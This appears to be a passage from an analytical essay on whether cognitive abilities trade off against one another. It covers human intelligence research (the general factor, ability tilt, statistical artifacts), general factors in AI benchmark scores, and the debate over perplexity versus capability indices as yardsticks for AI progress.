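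This comes close to showing that one ability improved while another got worse in the same person, which savant cases don't show. The trainees weren't randomly assigned to qualify or fail, so something else about those who qualified could have affected their memory. The figure was also one of several tests, so a single bad result might be chance. But taxi drivers have now done worse on this kind of test in three studies, which makes chance unlikely.

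The cause is less certain. Woollett and Maguire suggest that learning so many streets may use up the hippocampus's capacity to strengthen connections between its cells, which would leave less room for new associations. The smaller front part of the hippocampus is another possible cause, but the newly qualified drivers already had worse recall without having lost any gray matter there. Both the brain differences and the memory problems seem to fade in retired drivers, which is consistent with a capacity that can be reused. A mind with more of this capacity might learn London's streets without its recall getting worse.

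### Why evolution has not made people smarter

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why such costs exist. Genetic changes that improve memory can look very easy to make, so if a better memory were simply an advantage, it should already have evolved. They concluded that evolution had to balance competing demands. For example, a wider pelvis would make childbirth safer but walking less efficient.

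They distinguish compromises within a task from compromises between tasks. Within a task, a person often has to decide how long to persist before trying something else. In their example, staying on one goal for t seconds brings a payoff of 1 − exp(−0.6t), so each extra second adds less than the one before, and switching to a new goal takes five seconds. The average payoff per second is therefore (1 − exp(−0.6t)) / (t + 5):

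| Seconds on each goal | Payoff per second |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.040 |

Performance follows an upside-down U, rising and then falling as concentration lengthens. A drug that lengthens concentration would help a distractible person who moves on after one second, but harm someone who already stays for three. Studies of real drugs show some signs of this pattern. In a 2005 study by Randall and colleagues, modafinil, which promotes alertness, improved performance only in people with lower IQs. In a 2009 study by Farah and colleagues, amphetamine helped low scorers on a word puzzle and hurt high scorers. Chance could account for part of the amphetamine result, since people with an unusually good or bad score tend to score closer to average next time.

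Persistence is a setting, though, and a mind with the right amount does better than one with too much or too little, so the upside-down U does not represent a conflict between abilities. The best possible performance can also rise. If switching took one second instead of five, the best payoff in the example would rise from 0.104 to 0.237 per second, with about a second and a half spent on each goal.

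Compromises between tasks are closer to what Hoel has in mind. Suppose two abilities share ten units of some resource, and each ability's score is the square root of its share. An even split gives both a score of 2.24. Moving two units from the second ability to the first raises the first score by 0.41 and lowers the second by 0.50. Hills and Hertwig argue that if evolution has already found the best balance, any drug that boosts one trait will cause losses elsewhere that outweigh the gain. They conclude that a "supermind" enhanced in every domain is possible but extremely unlikely.

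Their evidence for specific conflicts is weaker than the theory. They cite savants, with the problems described above, and the finding that people with high working memory often fail to hear their own name in a conversation they have been told to ignore, but those people were doing what the experimenter asked. The theory also assumes that evolution has reached a balance, and that the balance is between things we care about. A change that improved every kind of reasoning but made people less fertile would be a loss in evolutionary terms.

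Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had taken up the same puzzle in a 2009 essay, *The Wisdom of Nature*. They accepted that evolved designs are often better than ours. To tell when people might improve on them, they proposed that anyone suggesting an enhancement should explain why evolution hasn't already produced it. A good explanation might be that conditions have changed since the trait evolved, that evolution was selecting for something other than what we want, or that it had no way to reach the better design.

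Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about human enhancement, but each of these explanations is easier to give for a machine. Brains use a lot of energy and food was scarce for most of human history, but a data center can draw on a power station. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, but it doesn't limit the size of a computer. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that human thinking evolved partly to win allies and status, so some of our biases may help us socially while making us worse at understanding the world.

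That post also gives examples of designs that evolution can't easily reach. Smaller, more densely packed neurons seem to help with complex information, but ours are already close to the size at which they begin to fire at random. In a larger brain, signals would take too long to travel between distant regions. Kaura concedes that silicon also has limits, and that brains still outperformed supercomputers on many simple tasks when the post appeared, mostly because so many neurons work in parallel.

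The rule only identifies compromises that might be avoidable, and someone still has to build a design that avoids them. Compromises that come from the task itself will remain. A machine that searches for something, like an animal, has to decide when to give up on one place and try another, and it will do worse if it stays too long.

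## Why human abilities rise together

People who do well on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory or reasoning tend to do well on the others too, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold. It is one of the best-established findings in psychology and the strongest evidence against the argument from tradeoffs. If abilities compete for the same brain tissue and the same hours of practice, we might expect people who do well on one test to do badly on others.

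The psychologist Charles Spearman reviewed earlier reports of such correlations in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) and concluded that all intellectual abilities have something in common. Researchers now call the statistical version of this common element the general factor, or g. In a 1993 book, John Carroll reanalyzed several hundred datasets and arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow skills at the bottom, broader abilities above them and the general factor at the top. The general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in intelligence test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021).

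### Extracting a general factor

A small example shows where such a percentage comes from. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, report how four tests correlated among about 11,000 military school recruits:

| | Analogies | Syllogisms | Memory for shapes | Verbal memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analogies | 1 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Syllogisms | 0.54 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
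| Memory for shapes | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Verbal memory | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Column sum | 2.21 | 2.14 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

The simplest method is to scale each of the four tests to a standard deviation of 1 and add up each person's scores. The variance of this total is the sum of the sixteen correlations, 8.54. A test's correlation with the total, called its loading, is its column sum divided by the square root of 8.54. The loadings are 0.76 for analogies, 0.73 for syllogisms and 0.72 for each memory test.

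Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that the total accounts for, and the four shares average 53%. Four unrelated tests would average 25%, because each test makes up a quarter of the total. Principal component analysis, a standard method, instead weights the tests to make this average as large as possible. Here the best weights are almost equal, so the average is still 53%.

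However, a general factor doesn't put people in a complete order. Suppose scores are normally distributed and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The chance that one of two randomly chosen people beats the other on every test is 67% with two tests, 18% with ten and 4% with fifty. With ten unrelated tests it would be only 0.2%. Positive correlations therefore make it far more common for one person to beat another on every test, but with more than a few tests, each person in most pairs still beats the other on at least one.

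### Where the correlations might come from

Spearman thought that the general factor reflected a kind of mental energy. Later researchers have proposed other common causes, such as processing speed, working memory and brain size. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) notes ample evidence that these matter, but says that psychologists don't generally accept any of them as the single cause. What the general factor implies for other minds depends on its cause. If the cause is processing speed, a faster machine might have an advantage on every test. If it is related to how human neurons get their energy, machines might have no general factor.

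Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a common cause. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small processes, which Thomson called bonds, and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of the 500 bonds each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, even though the bonds vary independently.

Critics of Thomson's theory point out that brain damage sometimes impairs one very specific ability, whereas damage to shared bonds should impair many. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards also correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem to have a lot in common. More recent simulations by Bartholomew and colleagues show that the theory can still account for the positive manifold statistically, but it leaves the bonds unspecified. If the theory is right, a general factor depends on how much the tests draw on the same bonds.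 In a population of machines that each contained a calculator and a chess program with no shared parts, skill at arithmetic would not predict skill at chess.

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A better memory helps a child learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies help the child remember more. They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Every ability has its own resource, K, which limits its growth, and each person's resources are independent of one another. In the main simulation, each ability eventually settles at:

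final level = K + 0.05 × (sum of the other 15 abilities)

With an average K of 3, the abilities end up averaging 12 and correlate at about 0.5 across people. The model includes no general ability, but someone with a slightly higher K for memory gets better at everything, rather than trading one ability for another. Raising that K by one unit raises memory by 1.14 and each of the other abilities by 0.19.

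The team also let some abilities hold others back, as when time spent mastering chess leaves less for other specialties. Even with about a fifth of the links negative, the average correlation stayed roughly the same, though individual correlations varied more. Many pairs of abilities could therefore conflict without eliminating the positive manifold.

Mutualism fits the finding that tests in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18, since abilities need time to influence each other. But it also implies that the general factor should get stronger as children develop, and the evidence for this is weak. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) examined data on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90 and found only a slight increase in the factor's strength up to about age 10. Differences in the number of subtests at each age may explain much or all of that increase. In *Differentiation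 in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025) followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade and found no clear trend in either direction.

If mutualism is right, a machine would develop a general factor only if learning one skill helped it with others. That happens in some neural networks, such as those that learn several related languages, but it wouldn't happen in a machine built from separately trained parts.

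Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, resembles Thomson's but describes the processes in more detail. Many different tests require executive attention, a group of processes that keep a goal in mind and filter out distractions. Other processes are specific to certain kinds of problems, such as verbal or spatial ones. To solve a problem, a person has to succeed at each kind of process it requires, and strength in one kind can't make up for weakness in another.

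Suppose someone has a 60% chance of managing the attention that a spatial puzzle requires and a 90% chance of managing its spatial part. They will solve the puzzle 54% of the time, and perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 60%. Weak attention lowers scores on verbal puzzles in the same way, so people's spatial and verbal scores correlate. On this theory, the general factor results from bottlenecks in human thought. A mind with plenty of attention might have a much weaker general factor, or a different one caused by another bottleneck.

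Researchers can't choose between these explanations from the correlations alone. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that the simplest version of mutualism produces exactly the same pattern as a single common cause that affects all tests equally.

### How a strict tradeoff can produce a positive correlation

None of these explanations settles whether abilities compete for resources. As in the earlier example of inventiveness and reliability, two abilities can correlate positively across people even if each person has to trade one for the other. In 1986 the biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong worked out when this happens for traits that draw on the same resources.

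Suppose each person has resources R and gives a fraction f of them to ability A and the rest to ability B, so that A = fR and B = (1 − f)R. Every point a person adds to A costs that person a point of B. If f averages one half and is independent of R, the average of A × B across people is (0.25 − var(f)) × E[R²], where E[R²] is the average of R squared. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.25 × E[R]², gives:

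covariance of A and B = 0.25 × var(R) − var(f) × E[R²]

If R has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the results are:

| Standard deviation of f | Covariance | Variance of each ability | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 52.2 | 60.3 | +0.86 |
| 0.05 | 30.7 | 81.8 | +0.38 |
| 0.10 | −46.0 | 158.5 | −0.29 |

Everyone in all three populations faces the same strict tradeoff. The correlation changes sign when the standard deviation of f is about 0.074, or 15% of its average. The standard deviation of R is also 15% of its average. So abilities correlate positively when people differ more, relative to the average, in how much they have (R) than in how they divide it (f).

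The positive manifold therefore doesn't refute the claim that abilities compete within a mind. But even if they do, someone with more resources can still dominate someone with fewer, as the large generalist dominated the small all-rounder in the first toy case. To find out whether human abilities compete, we would need evidence that, among people with similar resources, those who are stronger in one ability tend to be weaker in another.

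### Ability tilt

Some researchers look for such evidence in ability tilt, the difference between a person's scores on two abilities. Someone whose math score is higher than their verbal score has a math tilt. Coyle (2018), in *Non-g residuals of group factors predict ability tilt, college majors, and jobs*, used a related measure, the part of each ability that remains after removing the general factor. The math remainder correlated positively with other signs of strength in math and science, and negatively with signs of strength in verbal skills and the humanities. The verbal remainder showed the reverse pattern. Coyle concluded that people who invest in one ability do so at the expense of competing ones.

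The trouble is that arithmetic alone produces correlations of this kind. If two tests X and Y have the same spread and correlate at r, then the difference X − Y correlates with each of them as follows:

correlation with X = √((1 − r)/2)

correlation with Y = −√((1 − r)/2)

*What's in a tilt?* (Ganzach, Sorjonen and Pazy, 2025) analyzes an American survey in which math and verbal ability correlated at 0.763. Given that correlation, the formula predicts that math tilt will correlate at 0.344 with math ability and at −0.344 with verbal ability, and the actual figures were 0.343 and −0.345. People in this survey who were good at math were mostly good with words too, so the negative correlation between math tilt and verbal ability doesn't show that being good at math makes people worse with words.

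The same problem affects comparisons with a third test. Math tests usually correlate more strongly with each other than with verbal tests, so a math tilt will correlate positively with a second math test and negatively with a second verbal test, whether or not the abilities compete. Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025), in *Still spurious*, add that the same reasoning would imply that some people have invested in a large head at the expense of their verbal ability.

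Defenders of tilt replied that it helps predict job performance even after controlling for general ability and one of the two abilities. But tilt is the difference between the two abilities, so predicting an outcome from tilt and one ability is mathematically the same as predicting it from both abilities. Tilt adds nothing that the second ability wouldn't. Ganzach and colleagues still find tilt useful for summarizing which ability matters more for an outcome. In their data, a difference of one standard deviation in math ability went with 0.38 standard deviations more education, compared with 0.16 for verbal ability. These figures reflect the value of math in American education and aren't evidence that the two abilities compete.

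The defenders also argued that a tilt makes sense only between abilities that belong to the same factor, which would exclude comparisons with head size. Sorjonen and colleagues disagree, because time spent on the violin can't be spent on long-distance running, whether or not people who are better at one tend to be better at the other. They are right, so their criticism of tilt is not an argument against tradeoffs. Abilities may well compete for people's time, even though tilt scores can't show it.

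### Negative correlations after removing the general factor

The usual procedure for removing the general factor produces negative correlations even when there is no tradeoff. Researchers might remove the factor to compare people with equal resources, because if everyone had the same R in the model above, A and B would have a correlation of −1 and the tradeoff would be obvious.

The recruits' four tests can illustrate this. For each test, we subtract the part of a person's score that their total predicts, then correlate what is left:

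| Pair of tests | Original correlation | After removing the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analogies and syllogisms | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| Analogies and memory for shapes | 0.35 | −0.43 |
| Analogies and verbal memory | 0.32 | −0.48 |
| Syllogisms and memory for shapes | 0.29 | −0.50 |
| Syllogisms and verbal memory | 0.31 | −0.45 |
| Memory for shapes and verbal memory | 0.46 | −0.11 |
| Average | 0.38 | −0.33 |

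Every correlation is now negative, even between the two reasoning tests, which were the most closely related. This happens because each person's four remainders add up to zero, so someone who is above zero on one test must be below zero on another. If K remainders have the same variance v and an average correlation c, the variance of their sum is Kv + K(K − 1)vc. Since the sum is always zero, so is its variance, and c must be −1/(K − 1). That is −1 for two tests, −0.33 for four and −0.11 for ten. With unequal loadings the average is approximately −1/(K − 1), but the recruits' tests are similar enough that it matches to two decimal places.

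Another problem is that some studies remove the general factor from an ability, then adjust for the general factor again when they measure the ability's effects. *Spurious correlations in research on the effects of specific cognitive abilities* uses simulations to show that this double adjustment can produce negative associations between, say, verbal ability and math scores when there is no real conflict.

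It would be better to measure general ability with a separate set of tests, because the remainders would no longer have to add up to zero. A negative correlation between them would then be stronger evidence of a tradeoff. An experiment that randomly assigned people to practice one skill and tested whether another got worse would be better still. The study of London taxi trainees comes closest to this, although it did not assign them at random.

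### Weaker correlations among high scorers

Spearman also noticed that correlations between tests were lower among typical children than among children with special educational needs. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns, and some take it as a sign that more intelligent people are more specialized. In *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, Blum and Holling (2017) combined 408 studies from the previous hundred years and found that correlations and loadings fall, on average, as ability rises.

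The effect is not large. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning scores. A single component accounted for 43.6% of the variation in scores on seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. Bardach and colleagues also found signs of a small effect in American children. Of their 34 estimates, 26 pointed to diminishing returns, two pointed the other way and the rest were not statistically significant.

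Some of this may come from the tests rather than from the people who take them. A test with many easy questions and few hard ones separates weak candidates better than strong ones. Korneev and colleagues simulated such tests, as well as samples that overrepresented able people, and found that a modern statistical method could not clearly distinguish the results from real diminishing returns. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) shows that illness or low motivation could have a similar effect. A child who feels sick will do badly on every test, which strengthens the correlations among low scorers.

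If the effect is real, it fits a tradeoff fairly well. The same difference in how people divide their resources makes a larger difference in points when they have more resources to divide. In the model above, with standard deviations of 15 for R and 0.05 for f, the correlation between A and B is 0.55 in a group whose average R is 80, but only 0.21 in a group whose average is 120. This agrees with the prediction in *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* that people with more ability will have larger tilts.

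However, process overlap theory predicts the same pattern without any tradeoff. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of managing the verbal part of a verbal problem and a 70% chance of managing the spatial part of a spatial one. If weak attention limits them to a 40% chance on the rest of each problem, they solve 36% of verbal problems and 28% of spatial ones, a difference of 8 points. If better attention raises that chance to 95%, they solve 86% and 67%, a difference of 19 points. Better attention makes their verbal strength more visible while improving their results on both kinds of problem.

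Diminishing correlations would also do little to limit superintelligence, even if a tradeoff causes them. In a group of minds with an average R of 1,000 and the same standard deviations as before, A and B would correlate at −0.96, so most pairs of minds would be incomparable. Yet nearly all of these minds would score more than 350 on both abilities, while the average person in the original population scores 50.

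## One dimension in AI benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for AI models, such as school arithmetic problems or requests to fix faulty software. Researchers can treat models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, and look for a positive manifold among models as psychologists do among people. They find one, and it is usually stronger than the human one. It may not mean the same thing, though, because companies build models to do well on many benchmarks and release better models every few months.

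### Merging benchmarks into one number

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so a simple average wouldn't work. The hardest benchmarks didn't exist when older models came out, and developers often don't run new models on the easiest ones. Epoch therefore estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, using models tested on several benchmarks to link the easy ones to the hard ones.

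The method assumes that a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose s is 1 for two benchmarks, and a model with an ability of 0 scores 73% on one and 27% on the other. The easier benchmark then has a difficulty of −1 and the harder one a difficulty of 1. If a newer model has been tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 50%, its ability is 1, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the easier one. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

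In this formula, a model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Real models can depart from this pattern by more than chance, and larger departures mean that C leaves out more.

Epoch AI has also measured how similarly its benchmarks rank models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. If scores were normally distributed, two benchmarks with this correlation would put a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a benchmark typically predicts how models will rank in another category almost as well as it predicts how they will rank in its own. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but Epoch calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

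Some of this agreement comes from progress over time. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any two tests would rank the newer model higher. Epoch warns that such wide ranges raise the correlations, and that some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common.

### What the general factor measures

In 2024, the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported a general factor in language models. According to the summary of their study in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. The benchmarks seemed mostly to measure acquired knowledge, and Ilić and Gignac found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *A Neuropsychologically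 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The usual figure in people is 40% to 60%.

The difference may arise mainly because models vary so much in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects a model's number of parameters. Kearns analyzed scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, with a method that lets size influence several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared under this method, which also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method did.

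If Kearns is right, the general factor in machines mostly measures their resources. This would explain why it is so strong even if abilities compete. In the earlier model of people who divide their resources R between two abilities, the abilities had a correlation of −0.29 when people varied most in how they divided R. If we raise the standard deviation of R from 15 to 100 and change nothing else, the correlation becomes +0.85. Machines differ in resources far more than people do. The computation used to train language models has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, according to data Kearns cites.

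A strong general factor is therefore weak evidence against tradeoffs within each model, but good evidence that a model with a far larger budget tends to be better at almost everything.

### One deep ability or many separate ones

Greg Burnham discusses another explanation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on many separate abilities. They do so because customers want models that can do many things, so all the scores rise together.

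Burnham looked for evidence of either possibility by running a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores and gave every benchmark a similar, positive weight. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to some tests of vision and very hard mathematics.

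A colleague recognized the second component as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham thinks this reflects the companies' priorities. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. In a completely deep world, this should also have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, but it did not.

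Burnham calls this a bit of evidence for the contingent world, which seems about right. The second component was only borderline significant, and many of the scores were estimates. When a model had no score on a benchmark, Burnham estimated one from the scores of the five most similar models, which can make the data look more regular than they are. The component also doesn't show that training on coding made Claude worse at mathematics, since Anthropic may have put fewer resources into mathematics.

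Companies' strengths still differed in 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the mathematics version of the index, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. GPT-6 Astra is therefore ahead on the single scale, although neither model is better at both subjects. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found similar unevenness in a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, using 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. The model came first overall but was weak at software engineering.

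In the contingent world, Kelly and Hoel would be right that abilities compete, because a company with a fixed budget that spends more on coding has less to spend on mathematics. But this is the same kind of tradeoff as the line x + y = R in the first toy case, and a larger budget moves the frontier outward. Burnham doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from training models on everything. Progress would still depend on continued investment, because each ability would need its own data and computation.

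It is hard to test whether the general trend depends on what developers train for. Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that they have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the trend. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the trend seem to fail more often than it does.

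### Looking for tradeoffs beneath the general factor

Krakauer argues more directly that the general factor hides tradeoffs. The main analysis covers 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). A single component accounted for 90% of the variation.

To remove the effect of progress over time, Krakauer predicted each score from the model's release date and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The component then accounted for 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, ranging from 0.47 to 0.90. So a model that was better at science than its release date predicted was usually better at arithmetic too. These correlations don't rule out a tradeoff, because models released at the same time can still differ greatly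 in size.

Krakauer then removed the first component from the original scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another." But this average is not evidence of a tradeoff, because removing the first component from five tests forces an average of about −0.25, by the same arithmetic that forced negative correlations on the military recruits' tests.

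Individual correlations can still be informative if they differ from the average. The remaining correlation was +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, and +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. Correlations between a benchmark in the first pair and one in the second were as low as −0.80. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution, and suggests that there is a partial tradeoff between them.

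Yet two groups of related tests would produce this pattern even if there were no tradeoff between abilities. Suppose four tests form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and 0.6 between tests from different pairs. These correlations are all strongly positive, but if we remove each model's total score, they become +0.56 within pairs and −0.78 between pairs, which is very close to what Krakauer found. The results are good evidence that some benchmarks have more in common than others, but they don't show that a model has to get worse at arithmetic to get better at science.

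Krakauer also points out that some of the negative correlations persisted over time. Among four benchmarks compared in two successive periods, four of the six pairs were negatively correlated both times. With four benchmarks, however, the average correlation is forced to be −0.33, so most pairs would usually be negative in any period.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

If models are becoming more specialized, the general factor should weaken. Krakauer divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks:

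| Release date | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, the factor was strongest when all the companies were taking the same approach, using larger networks and more data. It weakened as they adopted different designs and began to train reasoning models, which do especially well on hard mathematics and science.

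The last row has too few models to support this. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period to destroy any real correlation between benchmarks. In about one shuffle in 20, the first component's share still reached 64% or more. This would happen more often with four models, so a share of 64% is compatible with no general factor, or with a strong one obscured by a few unusual results.

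The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more data, but it could happen without specialization. Suppose all four benchmarks measure exactly one ability plus some random noise, and correlate at 0.90. If the spread of ability among later models is half as wide and the noise stays the same, the correlations fall to 0.69 and the first component's share drops from about 93% to 77%. Benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered have a similar effect, because those models' scores can differ only slightly.

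In all the samples tested, Krakauer found no second component clearly larger than chance would produce. Haznitrama and colleagues, who had far more models, also found that a single factor was enough. So the general factor was still strong in their larger sample, and Krakauer's evidence for a decline is only suggestive.

### What happens when people take the tests

One dimension describes AI models quite well, but it works much worse when people are included. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten AI models. One test used matrix puzzles, which ask the test-taker to choose the figure that completes a pattern. In an earlier study, people solved about 81% of the picture version. The nine people the team tested solved only about 44% of a version written in symbols. By contrast, most models scored higher on the written versions of the team's tests than on the picture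 versions.

In another test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. The 11 human participants scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so memory was their main difficulty. The models always had a record of the earlier moves, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture.

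The models' average across the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their picture puzzle scores had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09). These figures are rough because they come from ten models or fewer. Still, the picture puzzle result suggests that a strong general factor can coexist with an ability it barely predicts, and that this ability can go unnoticed if nobody includes the right test.

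In September 2026, researchers extended Epoch's method to try to put humans and models on the same scale. They included nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single ability number can't represent this pattern, because whoever has the higher number should do better on both.

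The team therefore described each test-taker by four abilities and gave each benchmark its own weights for them. It named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and older question-answering tests. When the team hid individual scores and predicted them from the rest, the four-ability version did far better than a single index, leading by about 1,000 points on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33.

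The team estimated that the best models had probably passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the best model scored 95%, experts 81% and skilled people from outside the field 22%. The researchers caution that such tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science. In fluid intelligence, the best models had probably passed average people but were still behind experts. In agentic capabilities, they were about level with skilled generalists. Models trailed people on the older question-answering tests, but nobody had run those tests on the newest models.

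These results depend heavily on assumptions, because only about 6% of the possible scores were available, or roughly six for each test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and weights could explain so few scores. To get a stable answer, the team assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs of the analysis disagreed with the other six about where to place the human groups. As a result, some forecasts of when models would overtake people shifted by months or years.

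Because of the assumption about experts, this index also can't be used to test whether experts really dominate generalists. It allows only positive weights, so it can't detect a benchmark on which more of an ability is a disadvantage. It is good evidence that people and models have differently shaped profiles, but the number four and the exact positions are much less certain.

### Using the index to compare models

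A single number is very useful for some purposes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, with the speedup starting around April 2024. No single benchmark could track progress as well over that whole period, because the older ones became too easy. Epoch AI also uses the scale to estimate how much of the progress came from more computation and how much from better software. Both uses assume that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

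The index is less reliable for choosing between two models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. On Epoch's tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, 17 percentage points less than Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

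A 17-point gap between models that tie on the index isn't surprising if the tasks draw on something that has little weight in the index. The gap also doesn't show a tradeoff between abilities. If the tie is accurate, GPT-6.2 Astra must make up for this weakness on other benchmarks, but this profile could result from how OpenAI chose to train it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by a different single measure, perplexity, and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported common limits.

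Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 25% on average (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower is better for both.

Pachocki's case for perplexity is based on a view much like Burnham's deep world. Pachocki wrote that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, even though the field looks like a collection of techniques for separate tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in it accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

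Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes later. These figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, show how much difference that can make:

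| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capabilities index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and still scores 12 points below o3. So which model counts as more capable depends on which of the two scales is used. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

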